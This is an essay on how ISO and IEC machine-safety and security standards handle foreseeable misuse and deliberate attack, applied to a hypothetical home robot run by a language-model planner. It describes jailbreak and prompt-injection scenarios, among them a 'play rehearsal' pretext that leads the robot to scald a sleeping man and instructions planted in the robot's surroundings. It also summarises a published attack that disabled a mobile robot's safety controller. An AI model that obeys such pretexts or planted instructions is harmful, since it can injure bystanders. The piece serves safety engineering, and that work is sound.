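# Reasonably foreseeable misuse, deliberate attack and jailbroken robots in robot and vehicle standards

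## How a machine is judged safe, and what a language-model planner adds

Machine safety standards are published rules for designing machinery so that it poses only an acceptable risk of injury to people nearby. Many come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A maker who follows them plans for both the machine's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Intended use is use in line with the information the maker supplies. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is unintended use that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Separate security standards mostly cover deliberate attack.

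This division is harder to apply to robots that plan their actions with a language model. A person can prompt such a robot to do harm through its everyday instruction channel, without breaking in or altering its software.

A home-assistance robot might use an arm to fetch and carry things on its owner's spoken instructions. A language model, the planner, turns each instruction into a sequence of actions, such as going to the kitchen, picking up a mug and bringing it back. A separate safety controller limits the robot's speed and how hard it presses on anything it touches, regardless of the planner's output. To sell the robot, its maker would have to show that it is safe, and the usual starting point is ISO's risk process for all machinery.

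### The risk process

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), better known as ISO 12100, sets out that process. In order, the designer determines the limits of the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each, evaluates whether the risk needs reducing, and then removes the hazard or reduces the risk. Harm here means physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is any potential source of it. The process assumes that a hazard will sooner or later harm someone if nobody takes protective measures against it.

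The limits describe who will use the machine, in what space and for how long. They include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a behaviour that the designer leaves out at this stage may never be considered in the later ones. The designer considers the machine's operating modes, the training that users are likely to have, their age, strength, sight and hearing, and whether the setting is industrial or domestic. The designer also considers bystanders, including visitors and children who know very little about the hazards. For the home robot, this first step covers an owner with poor eyesight, a visiting grandchild and a cleaner who has never opened the manual. It does not cover harm to the cat, because ISO 12100 leaves out harm to domestic animals, property and the environment. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the guide for committees that write safety standards, usually cited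 as Guide 51, defines harm more widely and includes damage to property or the environment.

Next the designer looks for hazards in each phase of the machine's life. Some, such as a moving arm, are present throughout use. Others appear without warning, such as an unexpected start-up, which can result from a fault in the control system or an outside influence on it. For the home robot, the list would include fingers caught between gripper and table, a collision at the top of the stairs, and a dropped pan of hot oil.

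Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with the probability that it occurs. ISO/IEC Guide 51 splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, when a robot brings its owner tea, a scald can be serious, the owner is near the cup several times a day, the grip may slip, and someone sitting in an armchair cannot jump clear. Designers seldom have numbers for these factors. ISO 12100 accepts that many assessments will be qualitative only, and warns against treating a lack of recorded accidents as a sign of low risk. This warning is especially relevant to a new kind of home robot, which has hardly any accident history.

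The designer then judges whether the risk is low enough. It must be at least as low as the law requires, taking account of the current state of the art. A design that was acceptable one year may therefore be hard to justify later, once technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk. In weighing the options, the designer puts safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, and finally cost.

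If the risk is still too high, the designer reduces it in three steps:

1. **Safer design.** The designer changes the machine itself so that the hazard disappears or shrinks, for instance by fitting a weaker motor or rounding an edge.
2. **Protective measures.** The designer adds guards and protective devices against what remains, along with complementary equipment such as an emergency stop.
3. **Information for users.** Warnings, signals and the handbook deal with the rest.

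ISO/IEC base this order on experience. A property of the machine itself is likely to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be bypassed, and people do not always follow instructions. The maker therefore must not use information in place of a design measure or guard that it should have provided. A handbook warning telling owners not to ask the robot to hurt anyone would count as information, the weakest kind of measure.

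After each step, the designer estimates the risk again and checks whether the new measure has created a new hazard. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. In a factory, the employer can reduce it further with training, supervision, work permits and protective equipment. A private home usually has nobody in that role, so the maker of a home robot has to do more of the risk reduction than the maker of a factory robot. Guide 51 acknowledges this difference between homes and workplaces.

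### General, group and product standards

ISO 12100 is deliberately abstract, and the same text applies to a bread slicer and a printing press. It is a type A standard, which sets out basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. Two further layers of standards, types B and C, supply the detail. A type B standard covers a single safety aspect, such as noise or surface temperature, or a single kind of safeguard, such as the two-hand control that keeps an operator's hands on the buttons while a press closes. A type C standard gives detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines, and takes precedence where it departs from a type A or type B standard. Guide 51 has a similar scheme for products in general, with layers called basic, group and product safety standards.

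The layers also determine who assesses the risk. According to ISO/IEC, a committee can assess specific, known hazards itself and write the results into a product standard, or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer, who then follows a general process such as that of ISO 12100. The first approach saves effort and makes products comparable, but it only covers hazards the committee knew about. If the committee never considered that somebody might persuade a robot to injure a person, its standard will contain no requirement for this, and a manufacturer who wants to address it has to use the general process, with its broad language about foreseeable misuse.

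### Safety functions and performance levels

Many protective measures depend on a control system. If a worker opens the door of a robot cell, a switch has to detect it and the controller has to stop the arm. This stop is a safety function, which means its failure can immediately increase the risk. The home robot has two safety functions, the speed limit and the limit on contact force. Fetching tea is an ordinary function, because its failure only leaves the owner without tea.

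ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a type B standard numbered ISO 13849-1, gives designers a method for judging how far to trust a safety function. It covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, including software, and grades their ability to do so in five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. The designer first derives a required level from the risk assessment. The more the machine's safety depends on the function, the higher the required level. The designer then works out the level that the actual hardware and software achieve, and compares the two.

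The underlying quantity is how often, per hour, the function fails dangerously, meaning it leaves people without the protection. This depends partly on the structure of the system, which ISO 13849-1 sorts into five categories by how the system behaves when a fault occurs, and on how long components last on average before they fail dangerously. The designer also estimates what share of possible failures the system's own diagnostics would catch, and whether a single event, such as a power surge, could knock out two channels meant to back each other up. The design process, operating stress and environment also matter.

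A performance level therefore describes only how reliably a safety function works. It gives grounds for expecting the robot's force limit to hold, but it does not show that the limit is set at the right value or that the robot has the right safety functions. ISO 13849-1 leaves the choice of safety functions to the risk assessment or to a type C standard. A controller that measures only speed and contact force cannot detect what is in the gripper, so it can keep the arm moving slowly while the arm tips a kettle over somebody's lap.

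The same standard also excludes specific security measures, physical or digital, from its scope. According to a note, however, security problems can affect safety functions, and the note refers the reader to two technical reports on the subject.

### Safety and security

Standards writers distinguish safety from security, though German, for one, uses *Sicherheit* for both. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and treat tolerable and acceptable as synonyms. The definition doesn't mention causes, so a scald is the same harm whether the robot's gripper wore out, its owner misused it or a stranger tricked it.

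Whether a problem is one of security depends on its cause. IEC's *Security aspects* (2018), the counterpart of Guide 51 for committees dealing with security, defines security as the condition that results from measures ensuring "a state of inviolability from hostile acts or influences" (IEC's *Security aspects* (2023) has since replaced that edition). In other words, security is the protection of a system against unauthorised or malicious action. A thief who copies the robot's camera footage breaches its security but injures nobody. A worn gripper that drops a knife is a safety problem without an adversary. An intruder who switches off the force limit creates both a security problem and a safety problem, so both disciplines have to deal with it.

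Safety and security assessments are hard to combine, partly because they cannot estimate risk in the same way. The IEC notes that statistical analysis can give the probability of a safety hazard but often cannot give that of a security risk. The chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* goes further and rejects the use of probability in security altogether. There are good reasons for this view, since an engineer can measure how fast grippers wear out, while an attacker chooses the moment, repeats whatever worked and tells others about it. It may still go too far, because a maker can judge how difficult a trick is to find and how many people would have a reason to try it. Neither judgement yields a failure rate, however, so a designer estimating the risk of a deliberate deception under ISO 12100 will have little to enter for probability.

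ISO is trying to narrow the gap by revising ISO 12100. The second draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), extends the scope to artificial intelligence and to cyber threats and data corruption, where they affect safety, and adds a subclause on cybersecurity and protection against corruption. According to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides on a machinery-safety consultancy's site that sets out the French position, the first draft drew negative votes at the European level and the second drew them at both the European and international levels. France has two outstanding objections, neither of them about AI or cybersecurity. One concerns guards for moving transmission parts, and the other is that the draft's treatment of tolerable risk might let manufacturers accept risks they could have reduced. A third draft went out for comment in July 2026, in Britain as BSI's *BS EN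 ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) and in Germany as DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), with the German comment period running to 14 September. Until the revision is finished, manufacturers work with the 2010 text.

### What the planner adds

The designer of a conventional machine can list its tasks and search each one for hazards. A language-model planner makes up the task when it receives an instruction. The maker of the home robot can list its abilities, such as grasping, lifting, carrying and pouring, but cannot list every combination that an instruction might call for, and harmful combinations use the same abilities as helpful ones. The second draft of the revised ISO 12100 adds the self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence to the matters that a designer considers when identifying hazards. That addition would be of limited help here, because the same software that makes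 tea safely can cause harm when given a different instruction, without having evolved at all.

Developers train language models, or instruct them in advance, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an instruction worded to make the model comply anyway, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a play. Prompt injection is text or speech in the robot's surroundings or data that the model takes as an instruction, such as a note stuck to the fridge, a voice from the television, or a line in a recipe the robot has looked up. A jailbreak may well come from the owner, who has every right to give the robot orders, whereas a prompt injection comes from a source that should not be giving orders. The same sentence can be both, if it comes from the television and is also worded to get past a refusal.

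Suppose a visitor tells the home robot that everyone is rehearsing a play, and that its part is to empty the kettle over the man asleep on the sofa. The planner accepts the story, and the robot empties the kettle and badly scalds him. The arm moves slowly and presses on nobody, so the safety controller does not intervene, and both safety functions meet their performance levels. No component has failed and no one has tampered with the software. Under which rules should the maker have anticipated that someone could talk the robot into hurting a person?

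## What counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse

The visitor who talks the home robot into emptying a kettle over a sleeping man is misusing it in the everyday sense, but a maker only has to plan for misuse that it can reasonably foresee. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a product "in a way not intended by the supplier" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100 has almost the same definition, with "designer" in place of "supplier", and the medical-device standard ISO 14971 has "manufacturer".

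The 1999 edition of the ISO/IEC guide already covered reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, over a product's whole life. The current edition dates from 2014 and has been under periodic review since October 2024. People who work on consumer safety increasingly use "reasonably foreseeable use" to mean both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so a text that never mentions misuse may still cover it.

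### Two tests, and no mention of intent

The definition has two tests. The supplier must not have intended the use, and readily predictable behaviour must be able to lead to it.

To apply the first, a designer compares the use with the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, with the way people generally use such things. No handbook would list scalding as an intended use, so the visitor's request is clearly unintended use. But if the owner asks for tea and the robot misjudges where the cup is, the scald comes from intended use, and the maker has to deal with it as such. A maker gains little by describing the intended use narrowly, because a use that the handbook omits, or even forbids, still counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse if it is predictable. ISO/IEC acknowledge that many suppliers may feel their customers use products wrongly, but still want designers to allow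 for known human behaviour.

Predictability depends on who the users are. Guide 51 includes all types of users, among them children, older people and people with disabilities, and refers to the "collective experience of the end user population". Under this wording, even rare behaviour can be predictable. If one owner in ten thousand would order a robot to trip somebody, a maker that sells a hundred thousand robots can predict that about ten owners will. The maker must then reduce the risk to a tolerable level, but need not prevent the behaviour at any cost.

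ISO/IEC point standards committees to studies of human behaviour, injury data, recalls and the experience of end users to find out what people are likely to do. For machinery sold in the EU, the fullest official commentary is the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024). The guide explains how the Commission understands the definition, but only the Directive and the national laws that implement it legally bind manufacturers. The Commission expects manufacturers to draw on past use of the same or similar machinery, accident investigations and knowledge of human behaviour. The maker of a new home robot could learn from how people treat voice assistants and chatbots, including how they try to get round refusals.

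Neither test concerns the user's state of mind. A person who gives a robot the wrong order by mistake and one who does so out of curiosity may both be behaving predictably. The European Commission writes that certain kinds of misuse are predictable "whether intentional or unintentional", but adds that nobody can expect a manufacturer to take account of all possible misuse.

### The behaviour on ISO's list

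ISO 12100 gives examples of the behaviour that designers may have to consider, and the Commission's guide reproduces six of them from the 2010 edition. Applied to the home robot, they might look like this:

| Behaviour in ISO 12100:2010 | A possible case with the home robot |
|---|---|
| The operator loses control of the machine | The owner steers the robot by hand-held remote and drives it into a visitor |
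| Someone acts by reflex when something goes wrong | The owner grabs at a slipping pan and catches a finger in the gripper |
| Lack of concentration or carelessness | The owner says "pour it" while somebody else is still holding the cup |
| Taking the line of least resistance | The owner has the robot carry soup without a lid because that is quicker |
| Pressure to keep the machine running | A busy carer goes on using a robot whose grip has become unreliable |
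| The behaviour of certain people, such as children | A child hangs from the arm, or tells the robot to chase a friend |

Users usually make a decision when they take the easy way or give in to pressure, but not when they lose control or act on reflex. The European Commission mentions operators who use a crane without deploying its stabilisers, two people who work together at a press designed for one, and drivers of earthmoving trucks who leave the cab door open in hot weather, which defeats the air filtering and noise control. Many of these people know they are not following the instructions. The list therefore already includes deliberate acts, although none of the examples involves someone who wants to cause harm. Children are a partial exception, since a child may predictably want to hurt a sibling for a moment.

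The second draft of the revised ISO 12100 keeps all six examples. ISO adds psychological stress to the causes of inattention, and adds an example in which untrained or inexperienced operators accidentally disable a safety function. A more important change comes earlier in the draft, where ISO places any misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable outside the scope of a risk assessment. Designers must still consider cyber threats that could affect safety.

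The "or" in that sentence excludes illegal misuse even when everyone can foresee it. In the first draft, ISO put the exclusion in a note and said only that designers "should" consider attacks on cybersecurity. The second draft moves the exclusion into the main text and changes "should" to "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ISO standards. Voting on the second draft closed on 23 December 2025, but the wording could still change before publication, which a catalogue entry lists for April 2027.

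### Deliberate misuse of medical devices

Makers of medical devices have had to think about deliberate misuse for longer, because trained and well-meaning staff often depart from instructions on purpose. For example, a nurse who understands the purpose of an infusion pump's alarm may still silence it after a night of false alarms.

ISO 14971 governs risk management for such devices. *ISO 14971 Fundamentals* (Agarwal, 2023), a series for device makers, explains that clause 5.2 of the 2019 edition requires manufacturers to document reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Agarwal finds that industry does not understand the concept well, and stresses that it covers more than use error. A glossary entry from Serbia's national standards body, ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, gives the same definition with two notes. One extends predictable behaviour to all types of users, lay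 and professional. The other states that the misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The entry does not name the standard it comes from, but its wording matches ISO 14971. Guide 51 has no such note about intent, so whether its general definition includes intentional misuse is left to interpretation, while the medical definition includes it explicitly.

IEC 62366-1, the standard on the usability of medical devices, also uses the term "abnormal use". Usability engineers commonly summarise its definition as a deliberate act or omission that goes against normal use and that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way of controlling through the user interface. Sabotage is a typical case. *Abnormal use or foreseeable misuse?* (2025), guidance for device makers from the consultancy Johner Institute, advises them to distinguish abnormal use from foreseeable misuse and from errors in normal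 use, because the measures they must take depend on the type of use.

Intent alone does not make a use abnormal in this sense. The nurse silences the alarm deliberately, but the manufacturer could still reduce false alarms or make the alarm return after two minutes. The boundary also concerns only the user interface. Another measure, such as a mechanical limit on how fast the pump can deliver a drug, may still address an act that no better screen or button could prevent. For a robot, the equivalent question would be whether the maker has a reasonable measure left to try, and the answer may change as methods for controlling planners improve.

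Machinery law uses the term "abnormal use" in a quite different sense. The Machinery Directive requires makers to design machinery to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, and the Commission treats this duty as following from the duty to consider foreseeable misuse. Its examples of suitable technical measures include restricting certain controls to authorised people, stopping a vehicle from moving when the driver is not at the controls, and preventing a lifting machine from operating until its stabilisers are in place. An engineer who moved from infusion pumps to robots could easily misread the duty to prevent abnormal use as permission to ignore such use.

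### Defeating an interlock

An interlocking guard is a door or cover connected to a machine's controls. The dangerous parts cannot run until it is closed, and opening it while they are running triggers a command that brings the machine to a safe state. A worker who has to clear a jam every few minutes may tire of this and tape a spare magnet to the door switch, so that it registers the door as closed when it is open. Every part still works, but the worker has deliberately given the machine false information to make it do something its designer meant to prevent. Defeating an interlock is therefore the closest precedent in machine safety for a jailbreak.

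The second draft of ISO 12100 requires designers to take account, when estimating risk, of the possibility that users will defeat a protective measure and of their incentive to do so. ISO gives examples: the measure slows down production, is awkward to use, interferes with something else the user wants to do, or stops a task altogether. Users may also fail to recognise the measure or think it unsuitable for its purpose. They are more tempted to defeat a safeguard that is hard to keep in working order.

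ISO 14119, the type B standard for interlocking devices, turns this concern into a design procedure. As machine-safety engineers commonly describe it, the designer checks whether any task in each operating mode would be easier, faster or only possible with the interlock disabled, and if so, tries to remove the reason for disabling it. For example, a worker who has to adjust a moving part has a strong reason to disable the interlock, so the designer might add a setting mode in which the door can stay open while the parts move slowly, and only as long as the worker holds down a button.

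If a motive remains, the designer makes defeat harder. The designer can put the switch where it is hard to see or reach, and fasten it with fixings that ordinary tools cannot undo. If the actuator, the part on the door that operates the switch, is coded, a spare magnet will not work in its place. The control system can also check for implausible signals, such as a door that seems to have stayed shut all day on a machine that workers must open to load. The procedure concentrates on defeat by hand or with readily available objects, such as tape, wire, coins and common tools, and does not require a device that is impossible to defeat.

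The EU's Machinery Directive has a shorter rule to the same effect, that guards and protective devices must "not be easy to by-pass". The word "easy" means that guards need not stop a sufficiently determined person, but the rule does not exempt deliberate bypasses. The European Commission also tells manufacturers to pay particular attention to whatever might lead people to remove, disable or defeat guards.

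Suppose the maker of the home robot counts the planner's refusals among its protective measures. Some owners will have harmless reasons to bypass them. If the robot refuses to handle any knife, an owner who wants onions chopped will look for a wording that works, and that wording may then work for requests the robot should refuse. Treating every refusal as a gain in safety could therefore make the robot less safe. Following the approach to interlocks, the maker would make it possible for the robot to chop onions safely, so that fewer people had a reason to look for such a wording.

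A planner is harder to protect against defeat than a door switch. In the second draft, ISO warns that programmable controls create additional ways to defeat a measure unless design and monitoring restrict access to the safety-related software. The designer therefore has to identify where safety functions are not separate from other functions and to what extent people can access them, particularly remotely. The home robot's force limit is in a separate controller, which the maker can lock. Its refusals are in the planner, which the maker cannot lock people out of because they use the robot by talking to the planner.

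The precedent is also limited because a worker who tapes over a switch wants to make parts, often at risk to their own fingers. Removing the reason for the shortcut works well with such a person, but it would not stop a visitor who wants to scald the man on the sofa.

### Which robots, and whose behaviour

The standards for particular kinds of robot add little to the definition of misuse, but they determine whose behaviour the maker has to predict. The type C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1, *Robotics* (ISO, 2025), covers the robot itself, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the complete application that an integrator builds around it.

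The previous edition already required makers to give particular consideration to six matters in their risk assessments, including reasonably foreseeable misuse and the effects of a control failure, according to *Current Safety Legislation of Food Processing Smart Robot Systems* (2023), a review by Takács, Mason and colleagues for a project to automate pig slaughtering. The scope of the 2025 edition, which the compliance service Nimonik reproduces, covers significant hazards during intended use and under "specified conditions of misuse" that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The word "specified" appears to limit the scope to misuse that the committee wrote down, leaving other misuse to the general process of ISO 12100.

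The setting further narrows what misuse is reasonably foreseeable. ISO defines an industrial environment as workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Workers there have an employer, usually some training, and often a production target, so the obvious misuses to plan for are taking shortcuts and defeating guards. A child's prank or an order from a passing stranger is much less likely. The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety.

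This standard does not cover the home robot. It excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, along with medical, healthcare, military and law-enforcement robots. Part 2 has the same exclusions and also leaves out applications that lift or transport people. ISO 10218 could therefore cover a warehouse robot with the same arm and planner as the home robot, but not the home robot itself, whose users are far harder to predict.

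The closest product standard for the home robot is ISO 13482 (2014), which covers personal care robots. These include mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry, as well as robots that assist a person's movements and robots that carry people. The standard covers intended use and use under conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee. Where appropriate, it also covers domestic animals and property, so it may protect the cat that ISO 12100 leaves out. ISO's revision widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, which would include more machines that strangers can approach and speak to.

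A phrase such as "conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee" may or may not include misuse. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, treats several such phrases as equivalent to "reasonably foreseeable use" and leaves each committee to decide, in light of EU law, whether its standard should also cover misuse. Guide 51 is stricter and requires committees to consider both use and misuse. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a statement from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, also argues that standards should cover foreseeable misuse. A home robot's maker has good reason to follow the stricter view, because if a standard omitted misuse, the maker would have to address it in its own risk assessment.

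### Deliberate acts and harmful purposes

The definition of foreseeable misuse can be read as covering only mistakes and shortcuts, or as covering anything people predictably do on purpose, including acts meant to hurt someone.

There is a reasonable case for the narrow reading. All of ISO's examples concern people who are clumsy, hurried, tired or young, and the methods for dealing with misuse suit such people. A designer can remove the reason for taking a shortcut, but not a user's wish to hurt someone. Almost any product can also serve as a weapon, and few people would think a kettle badly designed because somebody could throw boiling water from it. Holding manufacturers responsible for every crime their customers might commit would blur the distinction between the person who does harm and the company that sold the tool.

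CEN and CENELEC come closest to adopting this reading. They say foreseeable misuse results from lawful behaviour and use in good faith. They call all other misuse "abuse", including use that the manufacturer could not reasonably anticipate and use that the user fully knows to be unlawful. They compare abuse to abnormal use in the medical standard, and see no need for standards writers or manufacturers to consider it outside certain areas, such as security. But they also state that foreseeable misuse may be intentional. A reading limited to mistakes would be hard to reconcile with their guidance, the Commission's guide or any of the rules on defeating guards. The dispute is over whether foreseeable misuse also covers acts with a harmful or unlawful purpose.

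The wording of Guide 51 favours including malicious orders, because the test is whether behaviour is predictable, and malicious behaviour often is. The ISO/IEC definition of safety also does not depend on the cause of the harm. The objection about kettles is much weaker once foreseeability is separated from the duty to act. A kettle maker could list throwing as a foreseeable misuse, find that no reasonable design prevents it, and stop there. A robot maker is in a different position, because the robot carries out the act itself and could check what is in the gripper and who is underneath before it pours. If malicious orders were left out of the assessment, nobody would have to consider whether such a check was practicable.

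Lawfulness is also an awkward test. Workers who defeat a guard may be breaking the law, since the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires them not to disconnect or remove safety devices arbitrarily. Read literally, the exclusion of illegal misuse in the second draft of ISO 12100 would therefore rule out some of the defeat of safeguards that the same draft requires designers to consider. ISO presumably has assault and sabotage in mind, but the draft does not limit the exclusion to them. The test also gives odd results in the home. A six-year-old who orders the robot to pour hot tea on a brother is too young to commit a crime in most countries, but an adult who gives the same order commits one. The robot's arm makes the same movement in both cases, and the same measure would prevent both injuries.

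The narrower approach is still relevant because it shows where European standards writers have been heading. CEN and CENELEC approved their document in August 2021 as optional guidance, without formal definitions, and suggested it as possible input to a revision of Guide 51. The exclusion in the ISO 12100 draft is consistent with this approach, and a recital in the EU's new machinery regulation refers to lawful behaviour. A maker could cite all of this to justify leaving out malicious use today. Including it fits the definition now in force better, though, and the maker would lose little if the narrower view prevailed, since many of the same measures also protect against misuse by children, pranks and badly worded requests.

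Whether a jailbreak counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse may therefore depend largely on what the person intended. If the visitor meant to scald the sleeping man, CEN and CENELEC would call it abuse and treat it as a security matter. If the visitor was showing off and felt sure the robot would stop before it poured, the misuse was deliberate and reckless but not knowingly unlawful, and a maker might have to plan for it even under their narrower understanding.

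## How security standards treat deliberate attack

The main security standard for machines with control systems is IEC 62443, a series that grew out of work by the International Society of Automation (ISA). The ISA committee first considered ordinary IT security standards, but according to ISASecure, a certification scheme for control products, it soon found that they could not ensure a control system's safety and reliability.

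The IEC 62443 series addresses industrial plants, so it does not fit a home robot exactly. However, ISO's standard for industrial robots now leads readers to the series, and the scope of the series is widening. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to the part on components, drops the word "industrial" from its description of the systems covered. CENELEC wants the amended text to support the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The draft went out for comment in February 2026, so its wording may still change.

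### Zones, conduits and seven groups of requirements

The first step is to divide the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar risks, and conduits, which carry communication between zones. IEC explains that the next steps are to assess the risk to each zone and conduit in detail and to set its target security level based on the threats and risks.

The home robot could have three zones. The first contains the safety controller and the motors, and the second contains the planner with its microphone and cameras. The third contains the maker's servers, which send updates. The maker would probably set a high target for the first zone, because an intruder there could switch off the force limit. The planner's zone is harder to protect because its purpose is to take instructions from people in the room.

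The designer then compares the target with two other levels. The capability level describes what a component can provide when somebody configures it properly, and the achieved level describes what the finished system provides. To close any gap, the designer turns to the requirements for whole systems in Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), and to those for components in Part 4-2. Both parts sort their requirements into the same seven groups:

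| Group | Purpose | Example for the home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Establish who or what is seeking access | The robot recognises the owner's voice |
| Use control | Enforce what each user may do | A guest can ask for tea but cannot change settings |
| System integrity | Prevent unauthorised changes | The robot rejects an update that the maker did not sign |
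| Data confidentiality | Keep information from unauthorised people | The robot encrypts its camera footage |
| Restricted data flow | Limit traffic between parts of the system | The planner cannot rewrite the safety controller's program |
| Timely response to events | Record and report violations | The robot alerts the owner to an attempted break-in |
| Resource availability | Keep essential functions running | The protective stop still works during a flood of network traffic |

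Each requirement has a baseline, and many have enhancements that apply only at higher levels. In the CENELEC draft, for example, a shared household account would satisfy level 1. Level 2 requires the robot to tell individual people apart, and level 3 adds a second proof of identity.

These groups address break-ins. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes one against the MiR-100, a mobile robot that transports goods in industry. The robot's Wi-Fi network had a default password and was not separated from its internal network. The safety controller had a default password too. An attacker could therefore download the safety program, make it ignore the laser scanners, and upload it again. The robot would still detect a person in its path but would no longer stop, and such robots can carry 250 kg. The same method could disable the emergency stop.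 The manufacturer has since fixed the problem. Authentication, network separation and integrity checks could each have blocked a step of this attack, but the visitor who talks the home robot into emptying a kettle takes none of these steps.

### The attacker each level assumes

The levels differ in the strength of the attacker they assume. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a page on a site about industrial control architecture, gives the usual wording, in which each level offers "protection against" a kind of violation. The CENELEC draft is more cautious and refers only to reducing the risk of misuse. Both also have a level 0, which has no requirements. The other four levels could look like this for the home robot:

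| Level | Attacker | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in particular, since the misuse is casual or coincidental | A guest's phone connects to the robot by accident |
| 2 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation | A curious neighbour tries the default password |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems, moderate motivation | Criminals write software that locks this model of robot and demand a ransom |
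| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to control systems, high motivation | A foreign intelligence service takes over a minister's robot |

Security levels describe an attacker and, unlike the performance levels of ISO 13849-1, give no failure rate. They also apply to each group of requirements separately, so a component can reach level 3 for system integrity and level 1 for confidentiality.

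The visitor with the story about a play most resembles the attacker at level 2, because talking is a simple means that requires no money or knowledge of control systems. The visitor's motivation may not fit that level, however. Someone who badly wants to hurt the man on the sofa may still do nothing more sophisticated than talk. Means, resources, skills and motivation rise more or less together on the scale, so it has no level for a determined person with simple means.

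Jailbreaks also spread, because an expert might spend weeks finding a wording that works, using software that tries thousands of variants, and then publish it for anyone to read aloud. Finding the wording would take a level 3 attacker, but a level 2 attacker could then use it. Conventional attacks spread similarly once somebody turns them into a ready-made tool. A maker should therefore consider both the person who finds the attack and the person who uses it when choosing the target level. But a higher target only helps if the requirements at that level would make a jailbreak harder.

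### Attackers with permission to speak

The CENELEC draft requires authentication at every external interface that gives people access, including user interfaces, so the robot's microphone would presumably qualify. Authentication would help against a voice from the television or a stranger shouting through the window, because the robot could ignore voices it did not know. It would not stop the owner, or a visitor whom the owner had registered as a guest, because the robot would correctly identify the speaker and still pour.

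Use control is more helpful because the component checks whether a user has permission for the requested action. From level 2, it also gives each user only the privileges they need. Under the draft, privileges may also depend on the time, place and means of access. The owner could let guests order cold drinks but not hot ones, or the maker could restrict pouring to the kitchen. Either rule would have protected the man on the sofa.

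Permissions usually cover kinds of action, but whether an action causes harm depends on the circumstances. An owner who wants tea needs permission to have the robot pour hot water. That permission also covers pouring it over somebody, unless the maker defines the action narrowly enough to specify what must be under the spout. The robot would then have to check what is there before each pour, and this check would protect people regardless of who gave the command.

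At level 4, the draft adds dual approval for actions that could seriously affect an essential function, such as changing a set point in a critical industrial process. A plant usually has a second operator who can confirm such a change, but an owner who lives alone has no second person to confirm it. In the visitor's case, the man on the sofa would be the best person to ask.

Two other requirements could help indirectly. Components that authenticate users must limit the number of failed attempts within a given time, then lock the user out for a while. People looking for a jailbreak also tend to make many attempts, so a robot could stop taking orders from someone after several refusals. However, the draft requires the limit only for failed authentication, and advises against automatic lockouts where somebody may need to respond immediately. An owner who has fallen and needs the robot to fetch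 a phone should not have to wait because it refused earlier orders. The draft also requires components to identify the person who takes a particular action. This could discourage a visitor from misusing the robot and help investigators afterwards, but it would not stop the robot from carrying out a harmful order.

IEC 62443 covers attacks by authorised people. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), better known as IEC TR 63069, reproduces the series' definition of an attack as a deliberate attempt to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. In an inside attack, somebody with authorised access uses the system "in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization". A warehouse worker who jailbreaks the employer's robot fits this definition well, and so does a guest who abuses the owner's permission. It would cover an owner who jailbreaks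 their own robot only if the maker's terms of use counted as the authorisation, because otherwise the owner is the one who grants access.

### How far input validation reaches

Input validation is the requirement that comes closest to addressing jailbreaks. In the CENELEC draft, a component must validate any data from an external interface that could affect its security. This is meant to prevent misinterpretation, such as "unintentionally interpreting data as instructions". That phrase also describes prompt injection well, as when a robot's planner obeys a note on a fridge. The draft also mentions SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model usually receives instructions and data together as text, so its maker has no equally dependable way to keep them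 apart.

In a jailbreak, the planner is right to treat the visitor's words as an instruction. The draft lists checks of "syntax, length, and semantics", and its examples are values outside the permitted range, invalid characters and incomplete data. "Semantics" could be read as including what an instruction would lead to, but none of the examples concerns this. A semantic check of the kind in the examples can reject an oven temperature of 4,000 degrees but cannot determine whether playing a part in a rehearsal will injure somebody.

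The wording seems to let a maker define every instruction that would lead to injury as invalid input, since the component only has to be "resilient against invalid input data". An evaluator would then need a way to decide which instructions are invalid, and the draft's examples are little help with whole sentences. The requirement is also the same at all four levels, so a maker who raised the target from level 2 to level 4 would add a second proof of identity and dual approval, but no stricter check on the content of an instruction.

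The rule on mobile code, meaning scripts from outside that run without installation, has a similar limit. Some planners write their action sequence as a short program, but the rule does not cover it because the planner writes it inside the robot. A check for tampering would also find nothing wrong.

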